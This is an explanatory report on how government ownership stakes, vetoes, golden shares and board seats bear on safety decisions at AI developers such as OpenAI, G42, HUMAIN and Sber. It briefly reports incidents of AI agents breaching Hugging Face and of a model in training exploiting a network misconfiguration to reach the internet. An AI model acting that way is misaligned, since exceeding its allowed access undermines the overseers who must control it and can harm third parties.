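# Government control over safety decisions at state-owned and state-linked AI developers

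## Owners, operators and safety decisions at an AI developer

Governments regulate artificial intelligence developers, buy their products and help pay for their computers. Some also hold shares in them or are considering it. Ownership seems to give a government the most direct say in a developer's decisions, including safety decisions such as whether to keep training a risky model or who can use it. How much say an owner has depends on company law and public law, and the rights that come with a stake often matter more than its size.

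An organisation that develops AI models is a *state-owned developer* if a government holds all or most of the votes in it. It is a *state-linked developer* if a government or its fund holds less than that, such as a minority stake, a special share or a right to appoint directors. The *operator*, as distinct from the owner, is the organisation that runs the activity day to day.

The usual international definition of a state-owned enterprise is based on control, as shown by votes and formal rights. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024), a non-binding standard from an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, covers enterprises in which the state has a majority of the votes or an equivalent degree of control. A right to appoint most of the board or the chief executive can amount to control, and so can a veto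 over important matters. A minority stake may qualify if a shareholders' agreement gives the state decisive influence, but genuine regulation normally does not count. The standard generally excludes non-profit activity in the public interest, so it might not cover a public institute that trained models and gave them away, even if a ministry controlled the institute completely. Because national definitions also vary, *Building a global dataset on state-owned enterprises* (Arikan, Medina and Ruiz Casas, 2026) applies a single definition firm by firm.

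The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) describes a bill before the US Congress, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, that would make certain AI companies transfer 50% of their equity to a government-managed fund, with voting rights and board seats. If votes followed equity exactly, the fund could defeat any resolution that needed a majority of all the votes, but could not pass one by itself.

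### Four roles of government

As *owner*, a government holds shares or other rights in the developer. As *regulator*, it makes and enforces rules that apply to a developer regardless of who owns it. As *customer*, it buys models or services and can write conditions into the contract or switch to another supplier. As *funder*, it supplies money or computing capacity, with or without taking shares in return.

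A single transaction can make a government both a funder and a part-owner of an AI developer. Britain's £500 million sovereign AI venture fund, which the Congressional Research Service lists among its examples, finances start-ups by investing in them. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) describes a similar move from funding towards ownership in India, where a public programme gives domestic developers funding and computing capacity, and reports suggest that the government could take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI, as a result. A government can regulate a developer without owning a stake in it. In November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, after OpenAI's AI agents had breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The state's attorney general called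 the breach one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

A state's different roles can conflict. Kalash warns that a state which owns part of an AI company may become less willing to investigate it or impose liability on it. This is a prediction, and Kalash gives no example of an AI regulator treating a company leniently when its government owned part of it. But the OECD describes a related difficulty in state-owned industry generally, where enforcement against a government-controlled enterprise sets one part of the government against another.

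### The decisions, in the order they arise

A *safety-critical decision* is one that can materially change the risk of serious harm from a model. OpenAI is a convenient example of a private developer because it has described publicly who makes these decisions, though other developers may assign them differently.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, reviews a model's capabilities and the planned safeguards. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without waiting for their advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and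 require reports, and the board may reverse a decision or impose another course.

This text dates from April 2025, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting it by August 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, still refers to the April 2025 text for details of who decides on deployment. Eight decisions matter most.

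1. Starting or continuing a training run. Managers do this in the ordinary course of business, within whatever limits the company has set. OpenAI sets a hard limit at the level of capability it labels Critical, at which a model could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Development must then halt until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further and calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues.

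2. Using the model inside the company. No customer is involved, which makes this decision easy to overlook, but staff may connect the model to the wider internet, the company's code and its internal systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal deployment as a stage of its own, between research and external deployment. Management decides, subject to the company's safeguards.

3. Releasing the model to outsiders. This is the chief executive's go or no-go decision. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, the company does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless further measures reduce that risk sufficiently.

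4. Publishing or transferring the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has a copy can run it and try to strip out its safeguards, and the developer has no practical means of recalling it. For unreleased weights OpenAI lists encryption, logging and approval by more than one person among its access controls. Those are security measures. The decision to hand the weights over would presumably rest with the chief executive, like other deployment decisions.

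5. Removing safeguards for a customer. A security agency might want a model that does not refuse requests about cyberattacks. OpenAI allows for different conditions of access for trusted users, and its executives decide how far to go. Here the customer may well be a government.

6. Halting a run or a deployment. In September 2026 a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the company's account, relates. OpenAI has also built a central system that can cut off further model output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. The power to halt without another party's consent is *stop authority*.

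7. Resuming. In a private developer this normally falls to the same management that ordered the halt, with the board above it. It deserves separate treatment, since anyone who can order a restart can undo somebody else's halt.

8. Disclosing an incident. Staff investigate, and the company works out whether the law requires a report. Its discretion is narrower here. OpenAI names one subsidiary as responsible for complying with California's statute and another for complying with the EU's code of practice, and an owner's preference for silence would not cancel a legal duty to report.

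In this scheme, the chief executive makes most decisions, and the board can overrule the chief executive. Shareholders have no role in these decisions.

### What shareholders, directors and managers decide

Owners are normally absent from a company's safety decisions. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many large American companies, the board manages the business or directs those who manage it, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Shareholders elect the directors and vote on certain large transactions, which need both their consent and the board's, as the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains. The directors set the company's course and oversee its officers, who run it from day to day. A legal textbook on Open Casebook says that shareholders do not run the business, though people may like to think they do.

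None of the eight decisions clearly requires a shareholder vote. A transfer of weights comes closest, because Delaware law requires shareholders to approve a sale of substantially all of a company's assets, and a company that permanently gave up its only valuable model might be making such a sale. Publishing a copy of the weights while keeping the original probably would not qualify.

A shareholder with most of the votes can ordinarily remove any director, or the whole board, without giving a reason. The Delaware Code makes exceptions. If the directors serve staggered terms, shareholders can remove them only for cause unless the charter provides otherwise. If one class of shares elects a director, only that class can vote to remove that director without cause. So a government with 60% of the votes may be unable to replace the board on demand. Even if it can, the new directors must then overrule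 or replace the chief executive, and they owe duties of loyalty and care to the company and its shareholders, regardless of who chose them.

Under company law, a minister who tells the chief executive of such a company not to release a model is only making a request. Ignoring a majority shareholder would put her job at some risk, and that risk gives the government a good deal of real influence. But an enforceable right to give her orders has to come from something besides the shares alone, such as the company's charter. A Delaware company's charter can move powers away from the board, let one class of shares elect particular directors, or give some directors more votes than others. A small stake that carries such rights can therefore matter more than a large one. The Congressional Research Service notes that Chinese government investments in AI firms often bring rights over certain decisions.

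The OECD likewise recommends that governments set out what they expect of a state-owned enterprise and let its board meet those expectations, without intervening in management. But it includes setting expectations about risk tolerance in the owner's role. On that view, a government could tell its AI developer how much risk to accept but should leave decisions about particular models to the company. This distinction may be hard to maintain in practice, because a disputed release can depend on a single judgement about whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

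### To block, to order, to appoint

A *control right* is a legally enforceable power to make, block or reverse a developer's decision. Governments can also exert power over the people who make those decisions, which is distinct from holding a control right.

The holder of a power to block can stop the company from acting by withholding consent. This power usually takes the form of a *reserved matter*, a decision that the company may not take without a named shareholder's agreement. A *golden share*, a share with vetoes or appointment rights out of proportion to its economic value, can carry the same power. The holder of a power to order can require the company to act. The clearest case is a statutory *power of direction*, which lets a minister or other official give binding instructions. The holder of a power to appoint or dismiss can change who decides, but the decision remains with the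 people appointed.

Suppose a developer has finished a model with strong hacking abilities and is due to release it on Friday. The developer's safety advisers think the safeguards are too weak, but its chief executive thinks they are good enough. The government wants to delay the release.

A government with a veto over releases can block one by withholding consent. This is quick and takes little expertise, but it only stops the release. The company need not improve the safeguards, and its staff can keep using the model internally unless the veto also covers internal use. A government with the power to give orders could also require another round of testing or a shutdown of the internal copy, within the limits of the statute. A government that can only appoint and dismiss directors must gather the votes, install new directors and hope that they agree with its view of the evidence. If the company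 releases the model's weights before then, the new directors may be unable to reverse the release.

In the reverse case, the chief executive agrees with the advisers and holds the model back, but the government wants it released, perhaps because a foreign rival has just launched something similar. A veto over releases would not help the government, because there is no release to block. An order to release the model would work if the law allowed one. Replacing the board might also work, and the delay matters less here because a model held back this month can still be released next month. The power to replace the board is therefore better suited to forcing a release than to preventing one.

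Whether a veto favours caution depends on the act it covers. If the developer needed the government's consent to suspend a service, the government could keep a model running that the operator wanted to stop.

### More caution or less

The strength of an owner's rights doesn't determine whether it will push for more caution or less. A government may want more caution than the managers do, since its citizens would bear harms that don't appear in the company's accounts. It may also want less, because its fund profits if the company grows, its security services may want a model without the usual refusals, and its ministers may fear falling behind another country. The OECD warns about both politically motivated interference and owners so passive that insiders serve themselves, and measures against one can make the other worse.

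Kalash would make public stakes passive. A ring-fenced fund would hold the shares, with its votes capped or suspended, and safety rules would come from general laws that independent regulators and courts enforce. This would remove shareholder pressure to cut corners but also shareholder pressure to take more care, so the proposal relies heavily on those regulators being good at their work. The American sovereign wealth fund bill instead gives the public fund votes and board seats. The choice between them depends partly on whether one expects governments or managers to be more careful. That expectation has to hold for later governments too, because a control right normally passes to the next minister unchanged.

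A developer's own rules can give its owner a way to influence safety decisions. OpenAI reserves the option to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without equivalent protection, provided that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, the company announces it, and its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's. A government anxious about a foreign competitor could press managers to use such an option, while a more cautious one would want its use to be a reserved matter.

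## Which AI developers have governments as owners

Governments own some AI developers outright and hold small stakes in many others. The public can usually find out who the owner is, but not what powers the stake carries. By December 2026, the United States had bought stakes in dozens of companies and had discussed buying one in OpenAI, but no agreed stake in OpenAI or its closest rivals had become public.

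Most information about who makes the safety decisions comes from the developers. Some publish a frontier safety policy, a set of rules for handling severe risks from their most capable models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, listed twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025. In the table below, "undisclosed" marks terms the parties have kept private, and "none known" marks rights that may or may not exist.

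| Developer | State holder | Size of stake | Board seats and special rights | Who decides on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology Innovation Institute (UAE) | Abu Dhabi government, through its Advanced Technology Research Council | All | Government council sits above it; special rights not known | Not on METR's list |
| G42 (UAE) | Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, alongside other investors | Undisclosed | The UAE's national security adviser is chair; special rights undisclosed | Company committees approve; one of them can halt projects |
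| HUMAIN (Saudi Arabia) | Public Investment Fund | All at its launch in 2025; plan to keep a majority | The crown prince is chair; special rights not known | Not on METR's list |
| Sber (Russia) | Russian state, through the National Wealth Fund | 50% plus one share | The finance minister has chaired the supervisory board; special rights not known | Not on METR's list |
| Makers of Apertus (Switzerland) | Swiss Confederation, through two federal universities | No shares | Public universities with their own governing bodies | Not on METR's list |
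| Zhipu (China) | Funds of several Chinese cities | Minority stakes | None known over safety | Not on METR's list |
| DeepSeek (China) | None at its founding in 2023; later holdings unconfirmed | Not known | None known | Not on METR's list |
| Sarvam AI (India) | Indian government | Small stake, reported as a possibility | None known | Not on METR's list |
| Start-ups in the UK's sovereign AI fund | British government | Varies; £500 million fund | None known | Varies |
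| Mistral (France) | Bpifrance, the public investment bank | Minority, undisclosed | None known | Not on METR's list |
| OpenAI (US) | MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund | Minority, undisclosed | None known | Chief executive; the board can reverse |
| Anthropic (US) | Funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi | Minority, undisclosed | None known | Company leaders, under its own policy |
| xAI (US) | Funds from Qatar, Oman and Abu Dhabi | Minority, undisclosed | None known | Company leaders, under its own policy |

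### Developers under government control

The Technology Innovation Institute makes the Falcon models. It is the research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council, which is part of the Abu Dhabi government, so neither body has private shareholders.

Saudi Arabia launched HUMAIN in May 2025 as a company of the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. HUMAIN builds data centres and develops Arabic-language models. In October 2025 the fund and Saudi Aramco, the state-controlled oil company, announced a plan for Aramco to take a significant minority stake while the fund kept the majority. The sale would mostly move shares from one part of the state to another.

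Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister, chairs both the fund and HUMAIN. He could ask HUMAIN to hold back a model as head of government, as chair of its owner or as chair of the developer itself. A formal veto would add little to that power, but it would leave a record of who blocked the release and in what capacity, which an informal request might not.

Sber, Russia's largest bank, develops the GigaChat models. The Russian state owns 50% plus one share, which is enough to win any ordinary shareholder vote, and finance minister Anton Siluanov has chaired the supervisory board. But AI is one part of Sber's business, and replacing the bank's directors would be a clumsy way to stop a single model.

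ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, released the Apertus model in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, which ETH Zurich runs. The Swiss federal government holds no shares in either institute, and its powers over them come from public law. The developers published the model's weights, so a government that objected would have needed to act before the release.

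G42 is harder to classify because it has not published a full breakdown of its votes, so outsiders can't tell whether the state holds most of them. "State-linked" is therefore a safer description than "state-owned". Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, holds part of the company. G42's chair is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. Microsoft bought a minority stake for $1.5 billion in 2024, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Shares that a member of the ruling family held privately would not formally belong to the state, though this distinction may matter little when he is also a senior official.

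### What G42 has published about safety

The Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, Mistral and G42 were among the companies that agreed at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish a frontier safety policy. Of the four, only G42 appeared on METR's list of these policies in December 2025. The other three may well have had internal rules, but the list included no policy that outsiders could use to check their conduct.

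G42 (2025) announced its Frontier AI Safety Framework in February 2025. The framework sets thresholds for two kinds of dangerous capability, biological threats and offensive cybersecurity. More dangerous models require stronger deployment safeguards and stronger protection for their weights, with four levels of each. The lowest security level allows open-source release, while the third requires encryption and more than one party to control access. METR finds that only six of the twelve policies on its list, including G42's, have conditions for halting both deployment and development. It finds that xAI's policy has conditions only for halting deployment.

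G42 gave oversight of the framework to a Frontier AI Governance Board. Aletihad, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, names four members, all of whom held posts at the company: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of technology risk, the general counsel and the head of responsible AI.

G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (October 2025) describes a more elaborate arrangement. A Frontier AI Governance and Sensitive Use Case Committee, which appears to have taken over the board's work, evaluates and approves high-risk uses before deployment. A separate Review Committee assesses AI products and systems before and after they go into use. The company's responsible AI team then signs off on projects. G42 does not say which body would prevail if they disagreed. Still, its committees have more formal power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which only makes recommendations.

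The Review Committee can ask for changes or extra safeguards and, "in extreme cases", halt a project that poses unacceptable risks. It appears to have the authority to halt projects on its own, because G42 mentions no need for anyone else's consent. That authority may not be very secure, because the Executive Council, the highest body, derives its authority from G42's chief executive, who could presumably change what the committees below it are allowed to do. Business leaders can also apply in advance for temporary exceptions to the company's responsible AI policy through a separate risk-management process.

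In G42's account of these bodies, the Executive Council reports to the company's board and, "as required", to shareholders. G42 does not describe the shareholders as approving anything or identify them there. It mentions the government as the overseer of AI ethics, through the UAE's Ministry of AI, but not as an owner.

Formally, Mubadala has no more say than Microsoft over whether G42 releases a model. But the Executive Council reports to a board chaired by the national security adviser, who could ask questions about a release or press the chief executive to change course without using any shareholder's rights. The published procedure can't show whether or how often this happens.

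### Small stakes in China, India and Europe

Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, raised money from funds linked to cities including Beijing, Hangzhou and Chengdu before it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. These funds may have different aims, and a city might invest mainly to attract jobs, with no particular view on how Zhipu tests its models. The national government could perhaps persuade several of the funds to act together, but their combined stake is not evidence that it has.

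Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, his hedge fund. Neither its origins nor its importance to China's AI industry shows that the state owns shares in it. Chinese regulators have authority over the company whether or not the state is a shareholder.

The terms of India's possible stake in Sarvam AI are not settled, so it is unclear whether the government would get a vote, a board seat or only a financial return. Britain's sovereign AI fund could obtain different rights in each start-up it backs. A fund usually has the most bargaining power just before it invests, so it can most easily secure a say over safety then.

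Bpifrance, France's state investment bank, joined Mistral's first funding round in 2023 and invested again later, but the size of its holding is undisclosed. More is public about the stake held by ASML, a private-sector Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing equipment. ASML took about 11% of Mistral in September 2025 and received a seat on its strategic committee, an advisory body.

### Foreign state funds in American developers

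Mubadala and G42, a company in which Abu Dhabi's state holds shares, set up the investment fund MGX in 2024. MGX invested in the American developer OpenAI the same year. It has also backed xAI, as have state funds from Qatar and Oman. Singapore's GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority have invested in Anthropic.

None of these investments shows that a foreign government can influence a release. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, so a fund with a few per cent of the shares could not elect one on its own. The funds might have more influence through money they have yet to invest. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026. A company losing that much needs to keep its investors willing to fund the next round, so they have reason to expect it to listen to them. However, no single fund gains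 a legal right to get what it wants, and other investors may be ready to take its place.

### The American debate over buying in

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been privately suggesting a government stake to officials before the idea became a public controversy. In April 2026, Lichtenberg recounts, Altman outlined a public wealth fund that would pay citizens a share of the growth from AI. Senator Bernie Sanders announced the sovereign wealth fund bill on 2 June, which went further by including votes and board seats.

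On the same day, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before release. The review was voluntary and did not depend on the government owning shares. Three days later he said that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which he described as making the public a partner in the AI revolution. David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, objected that nationalisation would speed up a fusion of companies and government. Hale (2026) reports in *'It would make 'em rich'* that by 22 June Trump was presenting a stake as a way to make Americans rich.

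In early July, OpenAI was reported to be considering giving the government 5% of the company, worth nearly $43 billion at the $852 billion valuation used by SAN, an American news outlet. Altman reportedly also wanted other American developers to contribute 5% each to a public fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend from oil wealth. The talks were at an early stage, and none of the other companies had said it would take part. SAN reported that creating the fund would probably require an act of Congress.

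*OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (Chivers, 2026) notes that Altman's earlier suggestions of public equity did not include the board positions that Sanders wanted. Without a board seat or a special right, a 5% holder could not block a release or force a halt. If its shares carried votes, it would have a small share of the vote on matters put to shareholders.

The government had obtained more specific rights in other deals. The U.S. Steel deal, which SAN describes as involving no equity, gave it a golden share with a veto over decisions such as plant closures. Its agreement with Intel lets it buy another 5% of the chipmaker if Intel loses majority control of its chip manufacturing. Officials could in principle ask an AI developer for similar terms, such as a veto over publishing model weights, but the reported OpenAI proposal included none.

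Trump's remarks in the autumn also concerned the financial return. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) summarises an interview in which he ruled out nationalising the leading developers but said he might take stakes in them. He pointed to a gain of about $60 billion on Intel. Anthropic and the administration had both denied discussing a stake. In the same interview, Trump repeated his opposition to AI regulation but threatened penalties for companies whose AI agents breached government systems. He did not suggest using shares to make the companies more careful.

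A government that held AI shares mainly for profit could see their value swing widely, as the value of the Intel stake has. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* put that stake at roughly $41 billion in October, after a peak of $61 billion. A safety halt might cause a similar fall, and ministers would then have to accept a visible loss in return for a reduction in risk that would be hard to measure.

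### From chipmakers to Nvidia

By late October the administration had announced 43 deals involving shares or warrants (rights to buy shares later). Mint counts 14 in semiconductors and at least 16 in minerals and other materials, and quantum computing is another large group. Analysts told the newspaper that many of the deals were unusually structured and relied on untested legal authority. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, published on 1 December, uses a count by the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. The article lists no stake in OpenAI or Anthropic.

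The United States government may already own part of a model developer, if IBM counts as one. IBM makes language models, and Lichtenberg includes it among the quantum-computing companies in which the government has some form of stake. That stake may be in a separate quantum business rather than in IBM itself. Even if it is in IBM, the government presumably invested for reasons other than the models and may have no say over them.

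Nvidia would be a clearer case if the US government bought a stake. It mainly designs chips, but it also develops models and is on METR's list of companies with a frontier safety policy. Trump said in November that it was probably not too late for the government to own part of Nvidia, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. By 1 December he was reportedly weighing an investment, according to CBS News, though he had also worried that one might expose the government to accusations of insider trading. No deal had been announced.

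Trump already had influence at Nvidia without a government stake in the company. According to Mint, Nvidia's board dismissed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, then reinstated him less than two weeks later, allegedly under intense lobbying from the White House. If that account is right, the government influenced who runs the company without a shareholder vote. Buying shares could make such pressure easier to apply, but the episode suggests that the pressure did not come from owning them.

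Tad DeHaven, an analyst at the Cato Institute, told CBS News that a government with stakes in companies is like a referee with an interest in the teams. Democratic lawmakers have also raised concerns that the deals lack safeguards to keep ownership from influencing regulatory decisions. The Democrats won control of Congress in November's elections, and DeHaven expected them to examine the government's stakes in 2027.

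Meanwhile, the administration obtained some commitments on corporate oversight through a voluntary accord with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, a Romanian report that cites Reuters, gives 31 December 2026 as the deadline for each company to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor. An independent committee of each board is to meet and review compliance by the end of January 2027. These commitments affect the companies' safety arrangements more than the reported 5% stake would have, and they involve no shares.

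### Which owners have a documented say over safety

No government has a published right, through the holdings in the table, to approve a model's release or stop its training. The closest known arrangements are the special management shares that Chinese state investors hold in some technology companies and the special rights at Yandex, a Russian technology company. Those rights may extend to safety decisions, depending on their exact terms.

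The states behind HUMAIN and Sber have enough votes to replace the companies' leaders, which gives them indirect power over safety decisions. At the Technology Innovation Institute and the Swiss universities, the government's power over safety decisions depends on whether their founding laws let officials give them instructions, not on ownership alone.

A company committee at G42 holds the documented power to halt a project. Public evidence shows state investment in Zhipu, Mistral and the American developers with foreign state investors, but does not show that those investors have any right over safety decisions. A government stake in Sarvam was only a possibility, and the reported US government stake in OpenAI had not become ownership.

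Investors often negotiate rights to information or consent in a shareholders' agreement, which a private company usually has no duty to publish. To find out whether Mubadala could block a release at G42, an outsider would need to see any such agreement and the company's constitution. The safety framework could describe the committees accurately and still omit a veto granted in another document.

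## Votes, board seats and directors' duties

A government that owns ordinary shares in a developer, with no special rights, can affect a safety decision only through the directors it helps to elect and the chief executive they appoint. It can lose that influence if it lacks the votes, if its directors disagree with it after seeing the evidence, or if the chief executive releases the model before the board meets.

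### How many votes it takes

Suppose a government buys shares carrying 60% of the votes in a developer with nine directors. If all nine seats come up every year, the government can replace the whole board at the next annual meeting. If only three seats come up each year, it needs two annual meetings to win a majority, which could take almost two years if it has just missed one. The developer may release several more models before a new board can overrule the chief executive.

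Company law and a company's own constitution set the thresholds, and these are typical:

| Share of all votes | What it usually allows | Use in a dispute over safety |
|---|---|---|
| More than 25% | Blocking changes that need a 75% majority | Can protect a safety rule in the company's constitution |
| Exactly 50% | Blocking anything that needs more than half of all votes | Can stop a merger, but cannot dismiss directors alone |
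| More than 50% | Electing directors and usually removing them | Can change who decides |
| 75% or more | Changing the constitution where that takes 75% | Can add a reserved matter, such as consent to publishing weights |

A quarter of the votes is a blocking minority only where the rules require a supermajority. In Britain, changing a company's articles takes 75% of the votes cast, so a holder with more than 25% can prevent it. Delaware's default rule requires a proposal from the board and approval by a majority of the shares entitled to vote. A government with 30% of the votes in a Delaware developer could not stop a charter amendment that the board and the other shareholders wanted, unless the charter required a larger majority.

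Under Delaware's default rule, the candidates with the most votes win, so a shareholder with 49% of the votes may elect no directors if the other 51% vote together. Some companies use cumulative voting, which lets a shareholder put all its votes on one candidate. With 1,000 shares voting and nine seats to fill, 101 shares are then enough to secure a seat (1,000 divided by ten, plus one). One director in nine can't stop a release, but she receives the board papers and can ask to see the safety evidence.

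Some technology companies give their founders shares with ten votes each, which can change all of these figures. Suppose a founder holds 20 such shares and outside investors hold 80 shares with one vote each. The founder has 200 of the 280 votes, or 71%. A government that bought out every investor would own 80% of the shares but have only 29% of the votes, so the developer would still be state-linked rather than state-owned. The government would bear most of the cost of a safety pause, but the founder could outvote it on every director.

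### When the state wants a costly pause

A government-appointed director owes the company the same duties as any other director. This is because the other shareholders have put their money under the board's control, and few would do so if each director could serve only the shareholder who nominated her. British law also requires directors to exercise independent judgement, so a minister can tell such a director what the government thinks but can't dictate her vote. She also can't give the company's confidential test results to his ministry unless the company has agreed.

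Suppose the government wants a six-week pause while outside experts study a model's hacking abilities, and the pause would cost the developer $600 million in sales. The director can vote for it if she believes in good faith that it serves the company, and she'll often have a decent case. If a serious incident would cost the company $10 billion in lawsuits, fines and lost customers, the pause pays for itself if it cuts the chance of such an incident by at least six percentage points. American courts generally defer to directors who inform themselves, act in good faith and have no personal interest in the outcome, so she needn't prove that her estimate was right.

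The decision is harder when the harm would fall on people outside the company. Victims might be unable to trace an attack to the model, or the damage might far exceed what the company could pay, in which case shareholders would lose only the value of their shares. The pause may then be right for the public but bad for shareholders. A director who supports it because the ministry wants it risks a lawsuit from the other investors. She could abstain, but that would not secure the pause for the government.

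A company's legal form can reduce this conflict. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. That gives a director more room to support the pause but doesn't oblige her to. If the state owns every share, no other shareholder can sue, though creditors may still object if the company is close to insolvency.

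### What the Intel stake does

In *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, Wu (2026) asks which forms of public ownership redistribute AI's gains and which strengthen public oversight. The US government's stake in Intel adds very little oversight. In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to take up to 433.3 million shares, about 9.9% of the chipmaker. Intel described the holding as passive, with no board seat and no other governance or information rights.

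Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, explains that the department must vote for the board's nominees and any proposal the board recommends, and against everything else. If the same terms applied at an AI developer and some shareholders proposed stronger safeguards against the board's advice, the government would have to vote against the proposal. Such a stake protects managers from other shareholders, including those who want stronger safeguards. Intel warned investors that the arrangement would reduce their influence.

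The department doesn't have to cast a vote that would break the law. It can also vote as it likes on actions that would breach the deal, seriously harm Intel's relationship with the US government, or impair Intel's ability to meet its obligations under the deal. These exceptions protect the government as a customer and a party to a contract. At an AI developer with such terms, the government might be free to vote as it likes on a resolution to stop selling models to the Pentagon, but probably not on one to pause a training run.

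The deal's warrants have more effect on what the company does. If Intel's stake in its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51% within five years, the government may buy up to 240.5 million more shares at $20 each. Intel's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) shows the company selling new shares at $95 in August 2026. Intel remains free to give up control of the business, but at that share price the government would gain about $18 billion from the warrants at the other shareholders' expense. A government could tie similar warrants to the publication of a model's weights. This would deter publication without a veto, but not if the share price fell below the exercise price.

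The government paid for its shares with about $8.9 billion that Intel was already due to receive under federal programmes, mostly grants for building factories. It also agreed to treat most of Intel's obligations under the main grant as discharged, as far as the law allowed. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* observes that the government got equity where it might have had a guarantee of new factories. An AI developer might want a similar deal, giving the government shares to escape a contractual duty to test its models. That would be bad for safety, because a court can enforce a specific duty, whereas a government holding shares on Intel's terms would mostly have to vote as the board wishes.

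### Whether the government may hold the shares

American law has no general rule that lets federal agencies buy stakes in companies. Lawfare finds one clear standing authority, a 2018 statute that allows the US International Development Finance Corporation, a federal investment agency, to take minority stakes. In other cases the administration seems to rely on broad wording about contracts and financial assistance. The CHIPS Act, which funded Intel's grants, neither permits nor forbids taking equity. In 2022 Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren proposed an amendment that would have required the government to take equity or warrants from recipients, but the Senate didn't adopt it. For a stake in MP Materials, a rare-earths miner, the Defense Department appears to have used Title III of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president support industrial capacity without regard to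 many other legal limits.

Two rules might restrict such deals. The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 lets an agency acquire a corporation "to act as an agency" only if a law specifically authorises it. A minority stake is probably allowed, but a controlling stake in a model developer that officials then steered towards public ends would be more open to challenge. The second rule is the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court expects Congress to speak clearly before the executive makes decisions of vast economic and political significance.

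These limits have had little effect so far because companies that agree to a stake rarely sue. Lawfare suggests that a competitor might sue, or a shareholder whose holding the deal diluted, or a firm that lost a grant or licence because it refused a stake. A developer that welcomes public money this year could also dispute the government's authority next year if officials use the stake to block a profitable release. Intel told investors that Congress, the courts or the executive could later find all or part of its deal unauthorised, void or voidable. The Commerce Department can also amend the terms on its own to comply with later changes in federal law.

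Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, quoted in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, says an executive order can't create a sovereign wealth fund. A proposal such as OpenAI's reported 5% stake would therefore benefit from statutory backing.

### S. 4825: half of every class of shares

A U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), would grant that authority and much more. Sanders introduced it in June 2026, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first. It covers companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI, including developers of models that took at least 10²⁵ computing operations to train. It also covers data centres, chips and advanced robotics.

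Under the bill, a covered company would have 90 days to separate its AI business from its other businesses, and the two could not share directors or officers. At a company like Google, the parent's board would lose its say over the models' safety before the government gained one. The bill also forbids an AI company to be "held by" any entity in another line of business. It doesn't define "held by", which could be read broadly enough to exclude corporate investors such as Microsoft.

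The company would then pay a tax in newly issued shares until the Treasury held 50%. If the company has *E* shares outstanding and the government is to hold a fraction *f*, the number of new shares is

*N* = *E* × *f* / (1 − *f*).

If there are 100 existing shares and the target is one half, *N* is 100. Issuing 50 new shares would give the Treasury only a third of the total of 150. *An End to AI Competition?*, from the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank that opposes the bill, works through the same example and notes that the bill overrides any company rule requiring the board or shareholders to approve the share issue.

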